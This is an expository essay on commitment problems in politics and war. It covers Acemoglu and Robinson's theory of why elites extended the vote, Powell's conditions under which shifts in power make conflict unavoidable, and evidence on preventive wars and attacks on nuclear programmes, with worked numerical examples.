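A ruler who makes concessions to prevent an uprising can withdraw them once the danger has passed. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a theory of democracy on this problem. Their paper *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) asked why the wealthy elites who governed nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people, who would predictably use it to tax them. (In Britain, taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927.) They argued that the elites feared revolution, and that only the vote could convince people that the rich would go on sharing their income. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) included the paper in the work on institutional change it credited to that year's economics laureates.

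In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, power shifts back and forth, rather than once and permanently as in Fearon's 1995 model. The public can seldom organize a revolt, but a depression or a lost war sometimes gives it the chance. Each time the chance passes, the elite grows stronger again, which puts it in the same position as the rising party in Fearon's model.

### What a promise is worth when only a threat enforces it

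Suppose the public has an income of y a year and the elite can transfer at most T to it in any year. (Transfers are limited because very high taxes would drive the rich to put their wealth where the state cannot tax it.) Each year the public has a probability q of being able to credibly threaten an uprising, whatever happened the year before. The elite pays T in years when there is a threat and nothing in other years.

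If there is a threat this year, the public can expect y every year, T now, and an average of qT in each later year. Discounted to today, that is worth

y/(1 − δ) + T + δqT/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by (1 − δ) turns this total into an equivalent constant amount per year:

y + [1 − δ(1 − q)]T.

This rearranges the 2000 paper's expression for the most an elite can offer without giving up power. The public compares that offer with what it could get by revolting. In the model, a revolution always succeeds and the elite loses everything, but the revolution also destroys some of the country's wealth.

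Let y = 50, T = 20 and δ = 0.95, and let a revolt be worth 60 units a year to the public.

| Chance of a threat in any later year (q) | What the elite's best promise is worth, per year | Payment in threat years that would match a revolt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70.0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 60.5 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 52.9 | 69 |
| 0 | 51.0 | 200 |

At q = 0.5 the promise is worth slightly more than a revolt, so the public accepts it. At q = 0.1 the elite would have to pay 69 units whenever there was a threat, but it can pay only 20. The promise fails whenever q is below about 0.47. At q = 0 the public has its last chance to revolt, and the elite can offer only a single good year, as in Fearon's model. Spread over all future years, that payment of 20 is worth only 1 unit a year.

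Here too, patience makes a settlement harder. If δ were 0.5, the promise at q = 0.1 would be worth 61 units a year and the public would accept it, because this year's payment would make up more of the total.

Acemoglu and Robinson treat the public as a single actor. They justify this by assuming that only people who join a revolution share the spoils, so nobody gains by staying out. The assumption fits a seizure of land better than a campaign for higher wages or legal rights, which people would enjoy whether or not they took part.

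### Why the elite offers the vote

With q = 0.1, the elite would gladly promise 10 units every year, which would match the value of a revolt. But the public knows the payments would stop when the threat did. If the elite extends the vote instead, the public sets the taxes itself and takes the full 20 every year, for a total of 70. The elite pays twice as much as it would have needed to if its promise had been enforceable, but it still prefers this to a revolution.

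The vote can secure future concessions that a promise of payments cannot, because it changes who will make later decisions. Acemoglu (2019), in the lecture slides *Institutional Change and Democratization*, describes this as converting de facto power, which comes from force, numbers or economic need, into de jure power, which comes from law and institutions. People who can threaten a revolution today may be unable to do so next year, but they may still be able to vote.

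If workers are organized well enough to threaten revolt often, the elite's promises are believable and it can avoid giving them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson thought this might explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced a welfare state in the nineteenth century without becoming a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote although their labour movements were weaker. But good organization may also increase what people could gain from a revolt, which makes the German case less clear. If a revolt were worth 61 units rather than 60, the promise at q = 0.5 would no longer be enough to prevent it.

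### Could the public punish a broken promise later?

In the argument so far, the elite always stops paying as soon as the threat ends. It might continue if it expected the public to punish it at the next opportunity. Both the 2000 paper and Acemoglu's slides conclude that this expectation lets the elite promise more, within limits.

Those limits can be quite generous. Suppose that if the elite ever misses a payment, the public will insist on the vote the next time it can threaten a revolt. With q = 0.1, the elite could then stay in power by paying 20 units in threat years and about 8.3 in quiet ones, which is worth 60 a year to the public. Seen from a quiet year, this costs the elite the equivalent of 9.4 units a year. The elite keeps paying because stopping would cost it 13.1, since it would eventually have to concede the vote. In this example the arrangement works as long as q is above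 about 0.05, a much weaker requirement than 0.47, but the public must remember a broken promise for years and then act on it together.

The slides describe another complication. When the elite's promise falls only a little short, people may accept a payment now because they expect to win the vote later. The elite may then hold out for a while, and revolutions sometimes happen. (Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) also issued a correction to the original paper.)

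Neither complication helps a public facing its last chance, because that public cannot punish the elite or win the vote later. Acemoglu and Robinson's result is therefore more secure for a public about to lose its leverage for good than for one that only has to wait a long time between opportunities.

The formula also assumes that q stays the same. Suppose instead that the public can threaten revolt this year and in about half of the next ten years, but never again after that. The elite's best promise is then worth 54.8 units a year, so a public that foresaw this would demand the vote now. A public that expected q to remain at 0.5 would think the promise was worth 60.5 and accept the payments. It would not discover its mistake during those ten years, because the elite would pay every time the public threatened revolt.

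### Reform under pressure in Europe

Acemoglu and Robinson supported their theory with the history of four countries. In 1831, after a year of rural riots, the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced a bill to widen the electorate. He told Parliament that he opposed universal suffrage and was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". In the 1850s Lord John Russell proposed giving the vote to better-off workers, but the House of Commons saw no need for it. Parliament agreed to a larger reform in 1867, after a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, and the electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. In Sweden, Conservatives who had blocked full male suffrage in 1917 gave way in 1918, after the revolution in Russia, when Swedish workers were protesting and Germany seemed close to a revolution of its own.

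This evidence shows that politicians who extended the vote were often worried about unrest, but it is weaker evidence that the worry was decisive. Grey was trying to win over a reluctant Parliament, so he had reason to stress the danger. Britain also had serious unrest that did not lead to reform for many years, including the Luddite riots of 1811–1816 and the large Chartist movement for the vote in the 1830s and 1840s.

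The 1832 Reform Act fits the model poorly. It raised the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. In the model, extending the vote works as a commitment only if the poor become the majority of voters. Acemoglu and Robinson suggested that adding a middle class to the model could explain gradual reforms.

### When the elite can take the vote back

A public that wins the vote just before losing its leverage has to hope that rulers won't take the vote back. The 2000 paper assumes they won't, because once people have voting rights and political parties, excluding them again is difficult. Elites have sometimes thought it worth the difficulty, as in France. The country introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of February 1848, but in 1850 a new law took the vote from 2.8 million men, and in 1851 Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup.

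Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, therefore allowed the elite to overthrow a democracy. In this version, the opportunities for both revolts and coups come in recessions, when people have less income to lose from disorder. Let W<sub>E</sub> and W<sub>D</sub> be the income the elite can expect from next year on if it rules and if the country stays democratic. Let t be the tax that the elite would pay this year and c the income that it would lose through the disruption a coup causes. A coup pays if

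δ(W<sub>E</sub> − W<sub>D</sub>) + t > c.

Now the public cannot make a believable promise. During a recession it may cut taxes, even to zero, to persuade the elite not to attempt a coup. It would also like to promise low taxes in later years, but it will raise them again once the recession ends and the danger of a coup passes. The two sides may therefore fail to agree on moderate taxes even if both would prefer them to a coup.

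The outcome depends on how costly revolts and coups are. Where a revolt is very costly, payments during recessions are enough to prevent it, and the country never becomes democratic. Where revolts are worthwhile and coups are very costly, democracy lasts and the public taxes as it likes. Where coups are moderately costly, the public keeps the vote by lowering taxes whenever a coup threatens. Where coups cost little, the country alternates between democracy and elite rule. Argentina, one of the countries the paper was written to explain, had coups against democratic governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

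The earlier example can show how much the elite might gain from a coup. Suppose a recession comes in one year out of ten, and its only effect is to make coups and revolts possible. The public taxes the elite 20 units in normal years and nothing in recessions. Under democracy the elite expects to pay 18 units a year, and the total, valued as of next year, is 18/(1 − 0.95) = 360 units. After a coup it would pay nothing until the next recession, when the public would force it to restore the vote. This would reduce its expected tax bill to about 250 units. The difference, discounted by a year, is about 105 units, so the elite stages a coup unless the coup would cost more than that.

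If the public can never threaten a revolt again, the elite will never have to restore the vote, and a coup saves it the whole 360 units. Discounted by a year, the saving is worth 342, more than three times as much as before. The elite therefore has a much stronger reason to take away the vote once the public has lost the threat that won it. The elite may also lose less from the disruption a coup causes, since some of that disruption presumably comes from people resisting.

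### Making the vote safer

Acemoglu and Robinson discuss several ways to protect a democracy, including a constitutional limit on taxes, which could reduce what the elite stands to gain from a coup. But a limit low enough to prevent a coup may leave the public with too little to make democracy worth having. Suppose a coup costs the elite 50 units. In the original example, in which the public can still threaten revolt, a limit of about 9.5 units a year would remove the motive for a coup. The public would reject that limit because it needs at least 10 units a year to prefer democracy to a revolution.

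If the public has permanently lost its ability to revolt, however, then with the same cost of 50 the elite will accept a tax of up to about 2.9 units in normal years but will stage a coup rather than pay 20. People who expect to become weak may therefore do better to secure a modest claim than a generous one that gives the elite more reason to attack it. Even the modest claim depends on the limit itself lasting, and Acemoglu and Robinson observe in *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence* that less-developed countries often change their constitutions.

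Another way is to redistribute land or education, which are harder to take back than a yearly payment. This also reduces inequality, so the majority has less reason to vote for high taxes and the elite has less reason to fear democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson think that land and education reforms helped democracy last in Costa Rica after 1948. But if the elite expects a reform, it has a reason to act before the reform takes effect. They cite the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973, which all followed actual or expected land reforms. After the Chilean coup, 43% of the land that Salvador Allende's government had expropriated went back to its previous owners or left the reform in other ways.

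Elites have also handed out land to avoid giving people the vote. South Korea redistributed half of its agricultural land in a 1949 reform, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, when both governments feared communist-inspired unrest in the countryside. Neither country became democratic until much later. Farmers who received land at least gained something that did not depend on a new payment every year.

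An elite with a sufficiently cheap and loyal army may refuse to give up land or extend the vote. In an extension of the 2001 model, the elite uses repression when repression costs less than the taxes the elite would pay under democracy. Those taxes rise with inequality, so very unequal countries tend to stay undemocratic. Very equal countries may also stay undemocratic, because their people have less to gain from a revolt. Democracy is most likely to emerge at intermediate levels of inequality.

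### Keeping the vote while losing its effect

An elite may not need a coup if it can control what elected governments do. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models an elite that spends money on de facto power, for instance by bribing politicians, capturing parties or hiring paramilitaries. Each year, the side with more total power chooses the economic rules and the next year's political system. Citizens can also spend money on power, they sometimes manage to act together in large numbers, and they have a fixed advantage whenever the country is democratic.

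In practice only the elite spends money, because it has few members and each gains much more from controlling the government than each of the many citizens would. If money buys as much power in a democracy as in a dictatorship, the elite will cancel out the citizens' democratic advantage. For example, if democracy gives citizens 10 extra units of power and one unit of money buys the elite one unit of power, the elite spends 10 units more than it would under a dictatorship and gets its way just as often. The elite spends until another unit would no longer pay for itself. It reaches that point at the same balance of power under either system, but has to spend more to get there in a democracy.

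The main example is the American South after the Civil War. The law abolished slavery and gave former slaves the vote, but landowners used intimidation, violence and obstacles to workers' movement to keep a system of large plantations and low-wage labour. They eventually took away black citizens' voting rights.

In this theory, political rights can still be useful. If the democratic advantage is large enough, the elite stops trying to offset it and democracy can become permanent. A smaller increase in that advantage may backfire, because it gives the elite more to fear from democracy and so more reason to spend. The theory is especially discouraging for a public that is losing power. If citizens could no longer act together, they would have only the democratic advantage left, and the elite would know exactly how much it had to spend to overcome it.

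When political institutions are harder to change than economic ones, the model can also produce what Acemoglu and Robinson call captured democracy, in which elections continue but economic rules favour the elite. So it is optimistic to assume that the vote delivers T every year. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that democracy does not reduce inequality everywhere, and that inequality tends to rise after democratization where land ownership is very unequal.

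### Reasons to extend the vote without a threat

Some scholars think elites extended the vote largely for reasons of their own. The simplest is that politicians wanted the votes. In 1866 the British Conservatives, led in the Commons by Benjamin Disraeli, helped defeat a Liberal bill to widen the electorate. The next year Disraeli passed a more radical bill, apparently to win the new voters' gratitude.

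Acemoglu and Robinson replied that the reform was a poor way to win elections. It increased the electorate by 145% in the towns but only 45% in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong, and the party lost the 1868 election. In Acemoglu and Robinson's view, both parties thought popular pressure had made reform inevitable, and each wanted to write the terms. They conceded that the defeat does not rule out that Disraeli was trying to win. The two explanations are also compatible, since popular pressure could have put reform on the agenda and party rivalry could have decided how far it went.

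Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argued that a wider electorate can benefit the elite itself by discouraging politicians from buying support with favours. Suppose a town has 200 voters and a budget of 1,000 units. A sewer would use the whole budget and be worth 6 units to each voter, while handing out the money would give them 5 on average. But a candidate can defeat one who offers the sewer by promising nearly 10 units each to just over half the voters. If the town has 2,000 voters, the same tactic gives each supporter less than 1 unit, so the candidate who promises the sewer wins. The original 200 voters may therefore favour extending the vote even if nobody is threatening them.

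In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), Ansell and Samuels argued that the main conflict is between economic elites. In their account, newly rich groups without political power worry less that the poor will tax them than that whoever controls the state will take their property. They press for elections and parliaments as protection against the established elite. On this view, growing inequality can encourage democracy if it reflects the rise of a new commercial or industrial class.

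Acemoglu and Robinson considered a related theory, that a middle class holding power only some of the time gives workers the vote to gain a permanent ally. They found little sign of this in Britain, where most middle-class politicians expected workers to tax them. They also doubted that Enlightenment ideas had changed the elite's values, because those ideas had spread across Europe long before Germany and Sweden became democratic. But they thought changing values mattered more than fear of revolution when women won the vote. Acemoglu's slides also mention a theory that employers supported a wider vote because they wanted a better-educated workforce.

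The disagreement matters for what happens to a public once it can no longer threaten a revolt. If elites extended the vote mainly because they feared revolution, that reason disappears with the threat, and the vote survives only if something else deters elites from removing it. If they extended it to get better public services or protection from one another, they have a reason to keep it that does not depend on the public's strength, but only while they need those services or remain divided.

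## How large, fast and certain a shift must be to cause conflict (2004–2017)

Many of the models of war and revolt described so far have the same structure, despite their different purposes. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) identified this structure and worked out how large a shift in power must be to make conflict unavoidable.

In each of the models Powell compared, either side can accept losses to lock in a share of future benefits, for instance by winning a war or staging a coup, but the size of that share changes over time. A side that is about to become weaker wants more than one year's benefits in return for holding back, and the other side cannot credibly promise the rest. Fearon's rising power and Acemoglu and Robinson's elite both face this problem. Powell later added preemptive attacks, because a side that holds back lets the advantage of striking first pass to its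 opponent.

### Civil wars and entrenched policies

Fearon's model of civil war follows the same pattern. A government is usually strong enough to ignore the rebels in one of its regions, but occasionally a shock weakens it and gives them a chance to fight. Suppose this happens in one year out of twenty, the region yields 1 unit a year and δ = 0.95. Suppose also that rebels who fight have a 10% chance each year of winning the region for good and a 10% chance of defeat. The government can credibly offer them at most the whole yield this year and again whenever it is weak, which is worth 1.95 units in total. Fighting is worth at least 7.9 units to them, even if the region yields nothing during the war. So they fight, although both sides would prefer a permanent division.

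This may help explain why some civil wars last so long. According to Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more and a tenth last over 25. After that much fighting, the two sides should know each other's strength fairly well, so misjudgement is unlikely to be why they keep fighting. Powell called the emphasis on commitment problems a research "bet", and thought uncertainty might still explain the start of many of these wars.

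Power can also shift through elections. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2002) models two parties that can either tolerate or abolish each other's programmes when in office. Suppose a party receives 1 unit in a year when only its own programme is running and 0.6 when both are. If each party holds office half the time, abolishing the other's programme gives each an average of 0.5, so both do better by tolerating it and receiving 0.6. If party A holds office only a fifth of the time, party B can expect an average of 0.8 from abolishing A's programme, and A is in office too rarely to punish B.

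When A does win, it can protect its programme with rules that make the programme harder to change but less effective. If those rules reduce the programme's value by a tenth, A can count on at least 0.54 units a year, compared with an average of 0.2 if it leaves the programme unprotected. Parties that expect to spend a long time in opposition are therefore the most likely to create rigid agencies. Earlier scholars had expected parties to do this when future control of the government was most uncertain.

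Evidence from American states supports de Figueiredo's version. He found that when fiscal conservatives were politically weak, they were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out individual spending items. With Richard Vanden Bergh, he also found that Democrats were more likely to impose procedural rules on state agencies when they thought their control was temporary. Powell considered this the strongest statistical evidence for the mechanism, but thought it had limited relevance to places with weak institutions. In a legislature, a change of a few seats can transfer a great deal of power overnight, and the law that transfers it also protects whatever the outgoing majority has locked in.

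That protection need not be absolute. In Powell's two-period model, the next government can change what its predecessor locked in, but it faces a penalty that rises steeply with the size of the change. Suppose the penalty is high enough that a hostile successor takes back only a quarter of the benefits. A party with an 80% chance of losing office would then give up to 60% of one period's benefits to put the protection in place, while a party with a 10% chance would give up at most 7.5%.

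### The size of the shift

Suppose the benefits are worth 1 unit a year, conflict permanently destroys a fifth of them, and δ is 0.95. The rising party's chance of winning is 0.3 this year and 0.7 from next year on. If the declining party fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 units a year, or 11.2 units in total.

The rising party can hand over the whole unit this year. From next year it could get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year by fighting, so it will not accept less, which leaves at most 0.44 a year for the declining party. The rising party can therefore credibly concede at most 1 + 0.95 × 0.44/0.05 = 9.36 units. The declining party fights because this is less than the 11.2 it can get by fighting now.

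In symbols, the declining party fights if

(1 − p1)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ[1 − p2(1 − d)]/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

(1 − d)(δp2 − p1) > d.

The left side is the increase in what the rising party can secure by force, expressed per year and with next year's value discounted. The right side is the bargaining surplus. Conflict follows when the shift is larger than the surplus. Dividing both sides by (1 − d) gives a form that is easier to use:

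δp2 − p1 > d/(1 − d).

Here the left side is 0.365 and the right side is 0.25. As δ approaches 1, this becomes the 25-point threshold from Powell's reply to Fearon's 1996 model.

If the balance of power never changes, the left side is negative and the condition cannot hold. Powell proved the general condition for a wide class of two-player games, measuring each side's power by what it can guarantee itself whatever the other side does. No way of negotiating will prevent conflict when the condition holds, and conflict is still possible when it does not.

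Fearon's 1995 condition is much easier to satisfy, because his rising party makes every demand. In this example it would later leave the declining party 0.24 a year rather than 0.44. If conflict destroys a fraction of the benefits instead of imposing a one-off cost, Fearon's reasoning gives

δp2 − p1 > (1 − δ)d/(1 − d).

The right side is now 0.0125, a twentieth of Powell's figure. Powell's condition assumes the rising party will concede as much as it credibly can.

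Many shifts fall between the two thresholds. A rise from 0.3 to 0.4, for example, makes the left side 0.08. That is enough for conflict if the rising party will later take everything it can, but not if the declining party will have an actual role in setting the terms, such as the right to make the offers.

### Whether real shifts are large enough

A gain of 25 percentage points in a single year would be extraordinary. Powell suggested in a 1999 book that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause war in this way, though he thought it very hard to choose realistic numbers for such simple models. In his later survey, he added that a side that is losing power can offset some of the loss by spending less on consumption and more on arms.

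Power may shift faster when a third party changes sides. Fearon and David Laitin studied 30 civil wars chosen at random from the 139 that began after 1945, and found that changes in foreign support were associated with the end of the fighting. Most of these changes did not seem to be responses to events in the war. Outsiders can therefore alter the balance quickly, although the study examined how wars end rather than how they begin.

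A smaller shift may be enough in a bad year. In one of Powell's models, the benefits vary from year to year, and fighting destroys all of the current year's benefits and a fraction of later ones. The rising party makes the offers. Suppose the benefits average 1 unit a year, fighting destroys a fifth of later benefits, δ is 0.95 and the declining party has a 70% chance of winning.

| Fall in the declining party's chance of winning by next year | Payment it needs this year to hold back |
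|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| 1 percentage point | 0.68 |
| 3 percentage points | 0.97 |
| 5 percentage points | 1.25 |

The rising party can afford 0.68 units in an average year, but not in a recession that halves the year's benefits. A fight would also destroy less in such a year. Borrowing or foreign aid could prevent conflict by letting the rising party pay more at once.

Conflict can occur even without a shift in power if keeping the peace is expensive. *War as a commitment problem* compares the cost of deterring an attack year after year with the expected cost of trying to eliminate the threat. If, for instance, two sides spend a quarter of all benefits guarding against each other, and a war would destroy a fifth but end the need to guard, no peaceful division can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

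### Slow shifts and patient parties

Colin Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, showed that slow but persistent shifts can also cause conflict. Powell's condition compares one year with the next, but a shift that is small each year may add up to a serious threat to the declining party over ten years.

If the shift takes k years, the rising party can hand over all the benefits for k years instead of one. Repeating the earlier calculation gives

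δ<sup>k</sup> × p(later) − p(now) > d/(1 − d).

In each row below, the rising party's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.7, conflict destroys a fifth of all benefits, and fighting now is worth 0.56 units a year to the declining party.

| Pace of the shift | δ | Left side (conflict if above 0.25) | Most the rising party can credibly concede, per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 0.95 | 0.365 | 0.47 | Conflict |
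| Eight equal yearly steps | 0.95 | 0.164 | 0.63 | Peace is possible |
| Eight equal yearly steps | 0.99 | 0.346 | 0.48 | Conflict |

The last two rows have the same pace and differ only in the parties' patience. When δ is 0.95, the first eight years account for about a third of the stream's total value, so eight generous years are a substantial concession. When δ is 0.99, they account for only 8%. By this calculation, conflict is unavoidable if the shift takes four years or less at δ = 0.95, or 23 years or less at δ = 0.99.

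People who struggle to pay this month's rent may give little weight to later years. If so, generous payments now could persuade them to accept a gradual loss of power that a more patient public would resist.

Peace in the second row still depends on the rising party sharing the gains from avoiding conflict. If it always takes as much as it can, waiting a year is worth 10.88 units to the declining party and fighting is worth 11.2, so even a shift spread over eight steps leads to conflict. To avoid conflict, the shift would have to take at least 14 years, or about 72 years at δ = 0.99.

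### When the rising party chooses whether to rise

Many of the largest shifts in military power result from a decision, such as the decision to build a nuclear weapon. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argued that such shifts should not cause war if the other side can see them coming. Suppose the jump from 0.3 to 0.7 requires an arms programme that the declining party will notice before it is finished. The declining party will attack, which leaves the rising party with 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 units a year on average. If the rising party already has 0.4 a year in peace, it does better not to start the programme, so the threat of war prevents the shift and no war takes place.

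This deterrence can fail if the programme is secret. Suppose the declining party has 0.6 units a year now and would have only 0.3 if its rival armed unnoticed. Fighting is worth 0.56 a year, so the declining party will attack if it believes the chance of a hidden programme is more than about 13%.

The rival risks attack whether or not it arms. It would arm if it were sure to be left alone, but would save the expense if it were sure to be attacked. When arming costs the equivalent of 0.1 units a year, the rival arms about 13% of the time in the only equilibrium, and the declining party attacks two-thirds of the time. In 87% of those attacks, the rival has no programme.

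If war destroyed 15% of the benefits instead of 20%, fighting would be worth 0.595 a year. A suspicion of less than 2% would then be enough to provoke an attack, and about 98% of attacks would be mistaken. Debs and Monteiro likewise found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to target a state that is not arming.

They used the theory to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In their account, American leaders expected an easy victory, thought that Iraqi weapons of mass destruction would greatly change the balance of power, and could not be sure that Iraq was not secretly developing them. Given those beliefs, attacking on ambiguous evidence could be rational, even though Iraq turned out to have no active programme.

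The explanation depends on how much doubt remained. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no revived nuclear programme by the invasion in March 2003. More inspections might have reduced the doubt further, but they could not have proved that nothing was hidden. The model also takes leaders' expectations as given, although the war cost far more than American leaders had expected.

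A party that would lose power can sometimes prevent the shift without fighting. Powell considered a ruler who could make a productive investment that would also help the ruler's opponents. Suppose holding power brings benefits of 1 unit in each of two periods, and investing 0.1 now would raise the second period's benefits to 1.5. A ruler with an 80% chance of keeping power expects 1.8 units without the investment and 2.1 with it. But if investing would cut that chance to 55%, the ruler expects only 1.725 from it and refuses. James Robinson used a similar argument to explain why some governments keep their countries poor.

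### When doubt is a reason to wait

The declining party may not know whether a shift is coming. If it waits, it may learn that it had nothing to fear and avoid a destructive conflict. But waiting is useful only if the party can still act after learning that the shift is coming.

Suppose again that the declining party has 0.6 units a year now, would have 0.3 after a shift and can expect 0.56 from fighting at today's odds. If it is certain to get a warning before the shift takes effect, it should wait however likely the shift is, because at worst it will fight a little later at the same odds. If it will find out only after the shift, it should fight now unless the chance of a shift is below about 13%.

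Most real cases fall in between, because a warning may or may not come in time.

| Chance that the shift will happen | Chance of a timely warning needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 20% | 38% |
| 50% | 85% |
| 90% | 98% |

A union that doubts whether new machinery will work can reasonably wait for a trial, as long as a strike will still hurt the employer when the results come in. But if the employer can install the machines everywhere before the union learns that they work, the trial is no use to the union. A public also needs time to persuade and organize people, so a warning early enough for a government with a standing army may be too late for a public.

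A party that is unsure about its decline may therefore have good reasons to wait at every stage, and then discover that it is too late for action to help.

### What fighting settles

The models of preventive war considered so far usually treat conflict as final, with the winner keeping everything that survives. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) pointed out in *The Armed Peace* that most wars end while both sides can still fight, as 67 of 104 wars between states did from 1816 to 1991. If those wars began because the parties could not commit to peace, the fighting must somehow have made a commitment possible, or they could not have settled.

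In their model, two sides get repeated chances to divide everything they own and stop fighting, but either can then launch a surprise attack. In one example, each side begins with 30 units of resources and they dispute a prize worth 12, for a total of 72. Each side loses 1 unit per battle, and each battle has an 18% chance of ending in one side's collapse, after which the other takes all that remains. In a surprise attack, only the victim can collapse.

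At first there is so much to win that even a threat to fight to the end would not deter a surprise attack. The sides fight 12 battles and, if neither has collapsed by then, make peace with 48 units left. Each then has 24, less than the 30 it would have kept by giving up the prize at the start.

The two sides would like to stop earlier but cannot. With 50 units left, a side that broke a truce would expect only one more battle before both sides settled at the next opportunity. Breaking the truce is worth about 28.3 units to that side and keeping it is worth 25, so the truce would fail. With 48 units left, the next chance for peace would come only after seven more battles. Breaking the truce is then worth slightly less than the 24 units from keeping it, so the peace holds. Leventoğlu and Slantchev concluded that the parties' desire for peace can prolong a war by making it hard for them to threaten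 a long fight.

In the example, only about 9% of wars last long enough to reach this settlement, and in the rest one side collapses first. The example therefore shows how fighting could lead to a negotiated peace, but not that it often does. Its shift in power also comes from the advantage of surprise rather than from long-term decline. Leventoğlu and Slantchev thought their results had wider implications, but destroying both sides' resources would not necessarily stop a rival's economy from growing faster afterwards.

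It is even less clear that action by a public will settle anything. A successful revolution may transfer control of the state, but a protest may win only a wage increase or a change of minister. Suppose the public faces the jump from 0.3 to 0.7 in the ruler's chance of winning, with d = 0.2 and δ = 0.95. If the public acts and succeeds, it receives all the surviving benefits, but only for a few years. If it fails, it receives nothing for that period. The two sides then bargain over what is left at the new odds.

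The victory would have to last at least six years to be worth more than one generous year followed by the worst terms the ruler could impose, and 16 years to be worth more than the best terms the ruler could credibly offer. A public that expects the ruler to reverse its gains within a year or two has little reason to act, even if it knows it is about to lose most of its power.

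## What declining states have done in practice

A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. His claim covers only a handful of wars, and those in Europe were the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870, and the First World War. All five may qualify if a war is preventive whenever the side that starts it fears for its future position. Britain and France fought in the Crimea to stop Russia from gaining at the Ottoman Empire's expense, and in 1870 French leaders feared a Germany united under Prussia.

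A stricter definition of preventive war would require that the side starting the war expected to lose relative military strength and would not have fought otherwise. The First World War comes closest to meeting it. The war of 1866 probably does not, because Prussia wanted that war and was gaining on Austria. Levy adds that power is the main issue in a preventive war and the particular quarrel is secondary, but leaders usually have a quarrel too, and historians disagree about which mattered more.

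Even an agreed count of preventive wars would not show how often decline leads to war, because Taylor started from the wars and looked back for the motive. If 100 states foresaw their decline, ten of them attacked, and nobody else started a war, every war would be preventive even though 90% of the declining states had stayed at peace.

### Expected shifts and the risk of war

To find out how often decline leads to war, researchers must include pairs of states that did not fight. They also need to know what leaders expected, which may differ from what happened. If a declining state attacks and wins, its rival never becomes stronger, so later figures will not show the expected shift that caused the war.

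*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson 2015) uses forecasts from a statistical model of future power to stand in for leaders' expectations. It finds that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war goes up, the other state in the pair becomes more likely to start one against it, as Fearon's theory predicts.

The result concerns relative risk, and wars are rare. If war began each year in one of every 1,000 pairs of states, a shift that doubled the risk would still leave 998 at peace. Hostility could also produce both the forecast of growing power and the war, because a state that expects a war will probably arm for it.

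Average forecasts can also obscure the shifts that matter most. A 10% chance of a 40-point jump in a rival's odds of winning has the same average as a certain four-point rise, but in the model in *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), less likely but more extreme shifts are the most dangerous. The study also extended Lemke's earlier test of pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, and found evidence that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely. That would make sense if rising states sometimes borrow against their future strength to satisfy a rival now, but lenders may also charge more when they expect war.

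### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Acquiring a first nuclear weapon is about as close as real states come to the sudden jump in power in the models. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. The attacks that governments considered and rejected are useful to include because they show restraint by states that had clearly seen a shift coming.

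Attacks on nuclear programmes have been uncommon. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which nuclear sites or materials in states without nuclear weapons were targeted. Some of these attacks, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. Others, such as Israel's strike on Iraq in 1981, did not lead to a full-scale war. States have therefore started fewer wars to stop nuclear programmes than the number of attacks would suggest.

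As they expected, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attacks were more likely when the two countries had already fought each other, when the country seeking the weapon was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policies diverged. Their estimate for past violent conflict was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which implies a range of roughly 0.9 to 4.8 on the model's scale. Past violence therefore probably raises the risk, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Other researchers later obtained the same estimate from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the judgements about which cases to count.

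Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did little to deter attackers. States were willing to accept serious consequences if they thought a rival might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive once it had them.

In Fearon's model, the declining party can have reason to attack even if its rival has no aggressive intentions. The rival's identity still matters a great deal, because the declining party stands to lose only what the two sides might later dispute. The United States had little to fear from a British bomb because it expected few serious disputes with Britain. Fearon's theory covers how big a shift must be, relative to the cost of war, to create a reason to attack, but not how much the two sides have to quarrel over.

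### Great powers that cut back

Most relative decline is slower, and the usual response is less dramatic. MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline*, compared 18 cases of acute relative decline among great powers since 1870. They found that these states frequently retrenched, meaning they reduced their foreign commitments to fit their shrinking means. The speed of decline could explain both how far states retrenched and in what way. They also thought other scholars had exaggerated how much democracy, bureaucracies and interest groups hinder retrenchment.

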